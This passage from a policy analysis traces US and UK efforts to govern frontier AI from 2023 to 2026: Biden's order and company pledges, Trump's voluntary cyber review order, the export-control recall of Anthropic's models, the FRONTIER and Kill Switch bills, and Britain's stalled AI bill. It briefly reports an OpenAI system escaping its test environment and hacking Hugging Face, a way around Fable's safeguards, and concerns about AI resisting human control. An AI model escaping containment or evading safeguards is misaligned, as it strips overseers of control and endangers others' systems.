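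A separate part of the order rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Biden relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks, and notified Congress in a message that the House printed as *House Document 118-75*. This part directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on the companies' machines.

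Most of the order's other provisions were instructions to federal agencies. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear or biological threats, the White House budget office had to set rules for agencies' own use of AI, and science officials had to write a screening framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Biden only encouraged independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to act.

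In July 2024 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that agencies had finished on schedule every task the president's order had set for the first 270 days. The Commerce Department took longer to make the duties on companies permanent. It began demanding reports from leading developers in early 2024 but did not propose a regulation requiring them every quarter until September. Neither that regulation nor the one for cloud companies was final when Biden left office.

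### Congress: forums, a roadmap and bills without a floor vote

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, wanted senators to learn about AI before they legislated. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* described a plan for at least nine "Insight Forums" with outside experts, on subjects from copyright to existential risk. The forums ran from September to December 2023. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence AI funding. The roadmap contained no bill, and on safety it mostly listed questions for the Senate's committees to consider.

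The most promising legislation concerned the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up inside NIST after Biden's order. No Act of Congress established the institute, so a later commerce secretary could close it. In April 2024 Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act to establish the institute in law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July, but the full Senate never voted on it. In September the House science committee approved a bill with a similar purpose, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, but the full House never voted on it either. In October more than 60 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, asked Congress to authorise the institute before the end of the year.

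Neither bill would have required developers to submit models for testing, which helps explain why the companies liked them. Proposals that would have imposed duties on frontier developers made less progress. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing advanced models in September 2023, but no committee approved a bill based on it. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill to create a federal office to review frontier models in December 2024, when Congress had about two weeks left. A bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar on AI in critical uses, such as infrastructure, won committee approval in July 2024 but also never reached the floor. All of these bills lapsed when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

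### What ended on 20 January 2025

Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order, and did so within hours of taking office. The order was one of 78 measures listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its instructions to agencies, including one to collect reports from developers, ended at once. The Defense Production Act remained law, so any later president could order the same reports again. The list did not include the order on AI data centres that Biden had signed six days earlier, which Trump left in force until July 2025. Trump's staff may have approved of its aims, or may not have reviewed it yet.

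Revoking Biden's order did not undo what agencies had already done under it, so three days later Trump signed another order, published in the Federal Register (2025), telling officials to review all of that work. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American AI dominance, as far as the law allowed. The order gave the budget office 60 days to revise its two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The office could not withdraw the memos without replacing them, because Acts that Congress passed in 2020 and 2022 required it to issue guidance. The replacements, issued in April 2025, kept extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses.

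| Measure | What it rested on | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on models above the computing threshold | Defense Production Act | Instruction ended; the power stayed in law |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | IEEPA and the 2015 emergency | Instruction ended; the rule was still a proposal |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Biden's order and two earlier Acts | In force until the budget office replaced them |
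| NIST's published AI guidance | NIST's own statutory role | Still available, for voluntary use |
| Company pledges | The companies' word | Never formally withdrawn |

Measures with some support from Congress fared best. A 2020 Act required NIST to develop its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, which NIST published nine months before Biden's order. Biden and Trump took their definition of artificial intelligence from the same passage of federal law.

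On the order's first anniversary, Brookings (2024), a Washington think tank, suggested that the order's aims might survive a repeal because agencies were doing so much of the work. This was partly right. The AI Safety Institute outlasted the order that had prompted it, but its director left in February 2025, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

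The pledges were not legally binding, so the new president had no need to revoke them. By their own wording they still applied, because no regulation had replaced them. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep to the pledges, and reported the answers in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, while OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce gave general statements about responsible AI or working with the new administration. That is a weak response to an easy question, but a company's reluctance to praise Biden's policies that month is little evidence that it had stopped testing its models.

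### How well the companies kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the most detailed attempt to check whether companies kept their pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the pledges. The promise on testing, for example, became three indicators: whether a company tested its models internally, whether it used outside testers, and whether the tests covered all the risks on the White House's list. With 16 companies, this made 480 scores. A company got a point only if its own documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

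The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Every company published something about its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Scores were highest on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, but they were inflated because companies that made no such models automatically got full marks.

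The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with eleven at zero by the researchers' count. The researchers give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another because they list Palantir at zero in the text but at 100% in their table of results. The average for red-teaming was only 35%. Half of the companies could show that they had used outside testers, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had shared non-public information with the government in a way that counted toward their scores. Both did so through agreements giving the AI Safety Institute access to their models.

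A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed anything, because Wang and colleagues had no measure of what companies were doing before July 2023. The early signatories may have scored well because they were already doing much of what they promised. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for instance, got a point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The evidence stops three weeks before Trump took office, so it cannot show whether companies did less once the pressure eased.

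The White House had no way of checking whether companies kept their pledges, because it asked for no progress reports and set no test for success. It would have needed that information to learn from the pledges what a statute should require.

### Was there any alternative to an order?

Biden's defenders can argue that he had to rely on an executive order because Congress was divided. Republicans controlled the House from January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT's release made AI a national issue, and Democrats had only 51 of the 60 Senate votes they needed to end debate. In the Brookings collection, Courtney Radsch blamed an "appalling absence of legislation by Congress", and Nicol Turner Lee warned that the order needed backing from Congress to protect it from partisanship. On this view, veto players kept Congress from passing a statute, and the order did not last because the election brought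 in a president who revoked it.

That is probably right for a law with binding duties on frontier developers, but it is less convincing for the bills to authorise the AI Safety Institute, which had sponsors from both parties, committee approval in both chambers and the support of the largest companies. Schumer, who had made AI a personal priority, controlled the Senate's schedule until the end. Some Republicans objected to anything that resembled Biden's order, and a single senator can use up days of floor time, but nobody forced a vote that would have shown how many were opposed. Lack of time and low priority seem to have hurt the bills at least as much as ideological disagreement. The White House also never sent Congress an AI safety bill, despite promising more than once to pursue legislation.

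There is less evidence that the pledges took the place of a law. Three months later the administration turned part of them into a legal duty, which it is unlikely to have done if it had been content with promises. The companies gave up little. FedScoop quoted Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America, who did not consider the pledges "game-changing commitments", and noted that many covered work the companies were likely to do anyway. Such undemanding pledges, made at a White House ceremony, fit Lyon's account of voluntary agreements under a weak threat of legislation better than they fit a bargain to stop a bill. The order was not purely symbolic either, given how much agencies did to carry it out.

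Trump's follow-up order gave American leadership and freedom from "ideological bias" as its reasons, so the revocation reflected a change of government and an argument about competition rather than new evidence about AI. The Biden administration had faced the problem de Figueiredo describes, because it had good reason to entrench its policy in statute but lacked the votes.

Without a new statute, the Biden administration could still have issued a final Commerce Department regulation under the Defense Production Act. The regulation would have survived the order's revocation, because the department would have had to repeal it through a formal process. Trump's officials could have done that, or stopped enforcing the rule in the meantime, but they would have had to explain publicly why developers should no longer report their safety tests. The department took almost eleven months to propose the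 rule and had not finalized it when Biden left office.

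## The United States, 2025 and 2026: a voluntary framework backed by export controls

For its first fifteen months, the second Trump administration mostly tried to remove rules on AI, but it kept the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation. CAISI continued to test models that companies volunteered, but focused more on foreign models and on demonstrable dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its access to American models depended on agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public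 reporting of test results.

State laws were harder to remove. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state AI rules, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, as AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act* recounts. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States that kept such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump also directed officials to draft legislation that would. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page policy document asking it to preempt state AI laws and not to create a new federal rulemaking body. By then Trump wanted an AI statute, but mainly to remove duties the states had created.

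### How a 90-day review became a 30-day one

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials who had dismissed national security worries about AI for months began to take them seriously. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some likened the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. The administration considered mandatory reviews and then dropped the idea, the Miami Herald reported.

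By May the plan was voluntary. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other partners. Trump intended to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives. The Washington Times (2026) also reported that the industry was worried about the length of the review. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, cut the review period to 30 days. Both versions ruled out licensing, so the companies seem to have won a shorter version of a review they could already refuse.

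| Part of the order | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | States a policy of working with companies and avoiding "overly burdensome regulation" | Any duty on developers |
| Section 2 | Tells agencies to strengthen their cyber defences and to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Where the money comes from |
| Section 3(a) | Creates classified tests of hacking ability; the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | The threshold, and every danger other than hacking |
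| Section 3(b) | Creates the voluntary framework, with up to 30 days' access and joint selection of trusted partners | What happens if a model does badly |
| Section 3(c) | Denies that section 3 authorises mandatory licensing | Powers that agencies hold under other laws |
| Section 4 | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Liability of the developer |
| Section 5 | Preserves agencies' existing powers and gives nobody a right to sue under the order | How a developer could contest a decision |

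The 30 days come before trusted partners, such as companies that operate infrastructure, receive the model. If those partners then receive it two weeks before the public, a developer that uses all 30 days waits 44 days to launch publicly. A developer can first ask the government whether its model is covered, and agencies must keep what they see confidential.

The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was good at helping to design a pathogen but poor at hacking would fall outside the framework. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, the concern of Biden's revoked order, to AI security. Biden's order required developers to report test results but did not give officials access to models. Trump's order invites developers to provide access and requires nothing of them. CRS warns of gaps if major developers decline or if 30 days is too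 short to find the risks. It also notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

The law firm Ropes & Gray predicted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order's review window, trusted partners and clearinghouse "could harden into de facto compliance expectations", which would go beyond what its wording required. This would happen through habit, without a new law.

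### Two models withdrawn and a third delayed

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, in any country, from using the Mythos 5 model and Fable 5, a more restricted version that Anthropic had released to the public that week. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

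Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which Roll Call traces to researchers at Amazon. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor software flaws that were already known, and found that other public models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government has not published its own account. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls (notice reproduced in Willison 2026), and access began to return the next day.

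Anthropic had already done much of what companies would be asked to do under the new framework. Before launching Fable, it spent weeks testing the model's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers. The company was still ordered to withdraw the model after its release.

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave access to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI's account of its talks with officials: "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

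Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August. They invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to the White House for an overview, but did not plan to publish the text, according to an Axios report that Techdirt quotes. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose institute depends on American companies' willingness to provide models.

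### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. He wrote both the article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, and the later list of open questions. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but thinks the steps together amount to one because the White House now decides what standards models must meet, who sees them early and when the public can use them.

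The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, gives a different account, presenting the order as a way to advance innovation, improve cybersecurity and protect infrastructure. Section 3(c) of the order plainly rules out any authority for licensing, but only under "this section", and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department therefore broke no promise in the text when it turned to export law, although the letter looked odd coming ten days after the order.

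Under a licensing system, a company needs official permission before it acts and faces a penalty if it goes ahead without it. No such requirement stopped Anthropic from launching Fable. The government withdrew the model later, which is closer to a product recall. The GPT-5.6 launch looks more like licensing, since OpenAI held back a finished product until officials were satisfied. Conner infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks before. The timing supports this, although OpenAI may also have shared the government's concern or wanted to keep its goodwill. One recall and one delayed launch suggest that the government can recall models and uses that power, at least implicitly, to back its requests. This could become a regular system of permission, depending on how the government treats later models, but the framework's secrecy makes that hard to follow.

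A company deciding whether to comply with a government request may care little whether the request is legally voluntary. Segerson and Miceli's reasoning about voluntary agreements applies here, except that the threat is an official sanction rather than a new law. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would lose $300 million if it had to withdraw a model, and thinks refusing a request carries a 25% chance of this. It will then accept any delay that costs up to $75 million. In their model the threat depends on the legislature, but here the president can act without a vote in Congress. This helps explain how an administration with no frontier AI law could get more from OpenAI in June 2026 than the Biden White House got from the 2023 pledges.

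### What a statute would have added

The export controls rested on a statute, though Congress wrote it for another purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act allows the Commerce Department to "inform" a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to every foreign national in the world, including those living in the United States, was unprecedented.

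First, there was no published standard. Anthropic did not learn from the letter what it had to fix. The department published neither the order nor its reasons, so other developers could not learn from the case what to avoid. Anthropic warned that if every flaw of this size led to a recall, nobody could release a new frontier model. Hashim made a similar complaint in *Government control of AI has begun*, writing that the White House could not "keep making it up as it goes along".

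Judicial review is also weak. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency in court. Anthropic could still have argued that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win. OpenAI had even weaker grounds for a lawsuit because it had agreed to a request. The lack of review is more troubling when officials may have other motives. In February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but outsiders cannot tell without published reasons.

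None of this is permanent. The export law will outlast Trump, but the practice of using it on AI models depends on whoever controls the Commerce Department, and a successor could drop or extend it without asking Congress. The testing institute is just as open to change, and Congress voted on none of the changes described here. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. The same month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies,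 according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

Anthropic argued that Congress should let officials block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner, a critic of the administration, wants a similar law, with a temporary power to restrict models, mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

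### The bills in Congress

Several bills would have created binding requirements. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill a year later.

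Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have preempted state AI laws for three years and written CAISI into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would do more harm than the rest of the bill would do good.

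On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised version of its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. Its duties increase with a developer's size, measured over three years:

- A **large** developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI, must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year.
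- A **very large** developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI, must also undergo assessments by private verification organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

The assessors would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a dangerous model could pass if its benefits were large enough. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to BillTrack50's summary, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Most of this would rest on public rules, unlike the June letter. Officials would have 180 days to issue the main regulations, after inviting comments, and would have to publish their reasons whenever they reviewed the size thresholds.

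The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) sets out the sponsors' different reasons for supporting the bill. Obernolte and Trahan wanted to reduce catastrophic risk while giving companies a single national standard. Scott Franklin, a Republican, liked that it spared start-ups. Erin Houchin, also a Republican, pointed to an OpenAI model that had just broken out of its test environment and argued that such incidents should not stay secret. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called the bill imperfect but wanted something that could pass.

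That incident, in which OpenAI's system hacked the AI company Hugging Face, also gave urgency to the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the same day. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to have a way to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. According to Roll Call, developers could be fined up to $2 million a day for having no such switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. Lieu argued that AI systems could "go rogue" or resist human control, and Moran presented the bill as a way to keep people in control while AI advanced. But a shutdown order would do little about a model that others had already downloaded.

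| Bill | Main federal power | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department | Introduced in 2025; not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frameworks, audits and emergency suspension | House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency shutdown orders | Introduced 23 July 2026; not passed |
| American AI Security Act | New mandatory requirements | Introduced 18 September 2026; not passed |

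LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides the record for the FRONTIER Act, and Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026) gives the date of the American AI Security Act.

In September the Senate came closer to a deal, as John Thune, the Republican majority leader, negotiated with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that their draft would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. The commerce secretary could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported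 that people involved thought the draft was the only realistic chance of passing a safety law before the November elections. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until safeguards passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Congress did not pass a safety law before the elections.

OpenAI was meanwhile lobbying for mandatory national requirements, so it probably did not see a federal law only as a burden. After June, a developer might reasonably prefer known duties to unpredictable requests.

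### Preemption, the midterms and a possible veto

Preemption divided people who agreed that frontier AI needed binding rules. Supporters feared that fifty states would write conflicting requirements. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress, not the states, must control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. Opponents feared that Congress would remove working state laws and replace them with weaker ones. On 16 September, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to Senate leaders asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed, standards set by the government rather than companies, and compulsory independent audits. The coalition wanted audits because voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026).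 ARI had earlier welcomed the FRONTIER Act as an improvement but called for critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

This disagreement affects whether any bill can pass. The White House and many companies want preemption more than anything else from Congress, so they have less reason to accept new duties in a bill that leaves it out, but including it loses the support of some safety groups and Democrats. The 99–1 vote of 2025 suggests that few senators will vote openly for preemption with nothing in exchange, so the bills of 2026 paired it with federal duties.

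The November midterms strengthened the Democrats' position in that bargain. WilmerHale counted 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. On those figures, Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but need five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end debate. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators, or slightly fewer if Democrats won the remaining seats.

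No frontier safety bill has reached the White House, so Trump has not had to decide whether to veto one. His March request makes a veto more likely for a bill that leaves state laws in place or creates a strong new regulator. The administration can also already withdraw a model by letter and delay another by request. A statute with published criteria and court review would limit that freedom, which gives Trump another reason to veto a bill. But no executive order can displace state AI laws, so a president who wants preemption needs Congress and may have to accept safety duties to get it.

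The new majorities can investigate agencies without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects hearings, document requests and subpoenas on how agencies handle AI, including what tests CAISI now runs and how staff changes have affected its independence. Committees could use the same powers to demand the unpublished framework. The pending bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first.

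## The United Kingdom: a promised AI bill under three prime ministers

Three British prime ministers have considered a law on frontier AI since 2023, and none has introduced a bill. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, thought it was too early to legislate. Keir Starmer, whose Labour Party won the election of July 2024, promised a bill. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister in July 2026, has not committed to one. All three have had a majority in the House of Commons, so they did not face the obstacles that stopped bills in the US Congress.

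### From "binding regulation" to "wherever necessary"

In a March 2023 white paper on AI, Sunak's government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own fields, but decided not to put them "on a statutory footing initially". It argued that new legal requirements could hold back innovation, and expected to legislate later, when parliamentary time allowed, to give regulators a duty to consider the principles. That October, a few days before the Bletchley summit on AI safety, Sunak asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".

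In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the government accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, "once understanding of risk has matured". It described duties that might one day apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but gave no date. PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* reported warnings from the technology industry that the country urgently needed new laws.

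Labour's manifesto that summer went much further. It promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing). The same sentence promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Rough calls this a similar commitment, but it was weaker because the government promised only to try to legislate. None of the about 40 bills that ministers listed for the session was an AI bill.

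Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was more definite than the speech. PoliticsHome quotes his promise to "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data", along with a warning that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". But in February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the new Trump administration. That summer they changed the plan to a "comprehensive" bill, which SEC Newgate, a public affairs consultancy, expected no earlier than mid-2026. More than 100 MPs and peers joined a call for urgent regulation of frontier AI.

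The comprehensive bill was also meant to cover copyright. The Commons and the Lords had just spent months disagreeing over whether AI companies should disclose the copyrighted works they train on, and ministers had promised to return to the subject. Covering testing and copyright together made some sense, but it also made the bill harder to agree on. Testing rules alone would have affected a handful of developers, but adding copyright would also involve publishers, musicians and film companies, any of whom could hold up the testing rules over an unrelated copyright dispute.

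The bill did not appear in 2026 either. In a Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one speaker complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" over AI safety for fear of impeding growth. Rough found in October that ministers had still not introduced legislation to carry out the manifesto promise. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given them the power to make regulations on AI safety, aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it.

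After Burnham took office, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, on 4 September about the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, sent a similar enquiry. Narayan (2026) replied to Byrne on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

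At Labour's conference soon afterwards, Narayan declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. Breese quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who told Tech Policy Press that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Even a ban on training in Britain would leave most of the problem, because the frontier models people use there come from abroad.

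The clearest statement of policy came on 12 October, when Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that "We will legislate wherever necessary." Ministers decide what is necessary, so nobody could say that the government had broken this promise. A little over two years earlier, Labour had said which companies it would regulate, but the new promise did not specify any.

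Narayan defended the policy by comparing AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that institutions with expertise matter as much as laws, and presented AISI, with its hundred or so technical experts, as one. The history only partly supports his argument, because an Act of Parliament created the inspectors' posts and gave them the right to enter a factory while it was working, which AISI does not have.

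### Work on compulsory testing and the end of a department

Labour may have made more progress in private than its public statements suggest. The Guardian reported in September 2026 that ministers under Starmer had begun work on making pre-release testing compulsory. This fits the Tony Blair Institute's earlier description of a bill in preparation, though ministers published no draft to show how far officials had got. The work lapsed in Starmer's last months as prime minister, and Burnham then abolished the department responsible for it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

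According to the Guardian, the work had stopped before Burnham became prime minister, so when he removed the officials' department he was not cancelling a bill that was about to appear. He also kept the same minister in charge of AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that Narayan, previously a junior minister for AI at DSIT, became minister of state on 20 July, working jointly for the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, with the right to attend Cabinet. The committee was encouraged by this continuity.

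The reorganisation could still have made a bill harder to produce, because it spread responsibility for AI more widely. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a press release on the measures Narayan announced in October, came from the Cabinet Office, AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department for digital and culture policy. Jonathan Reynolds, who became business secretary, has to weigh AI safety against trade and investment, whereas the secretary of state in DSIT could have made an AI bill the department's main business.

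Burnham also had no strong views on AI when he became prime minister. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports him saying that colleagues had to persuade him to have a Cabinet minister for AI at all. The technology secretary who had promised the bill under an earlier prime minister left that post in September 2025, and by the summer of 2026 few people in government felt responsible for the promise.

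### The case for a law in autumn 2026

Pressure on the government grew quickly from September. At an event in Parliament on the 7th, researchers and lawmakers called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory basis for AISI (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

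The committee focused mostly on harms people already suffer, such as sexualised deepfakes, facial recognition without consent and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. It found that several regulators each covered part of the problem and that nobody coordinated them. It also objected that large developers could pass legal liability to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses usually know less about the risks and can do less to prevent them. Its proposed law would ban the most dangerous uses, regulate others according to risk and place responsibility on whoever could best prevent the harm. The proposal is much broader than the manifesto promise, which concerned only the few companies developing the most powerful models.

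The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt with frontier models directly. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said that companies must not have "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". Five weeks later the committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identified ten gaps in British law and policy. Each gap raises a practical question for anyone drafting a bill.

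| Gap identified by the committee | What a bill would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | How much danger is too much, and who decides |
| Legal powers of access to models | Whether AISI can demand a model, and how early |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Who verifies a developer's own test results |
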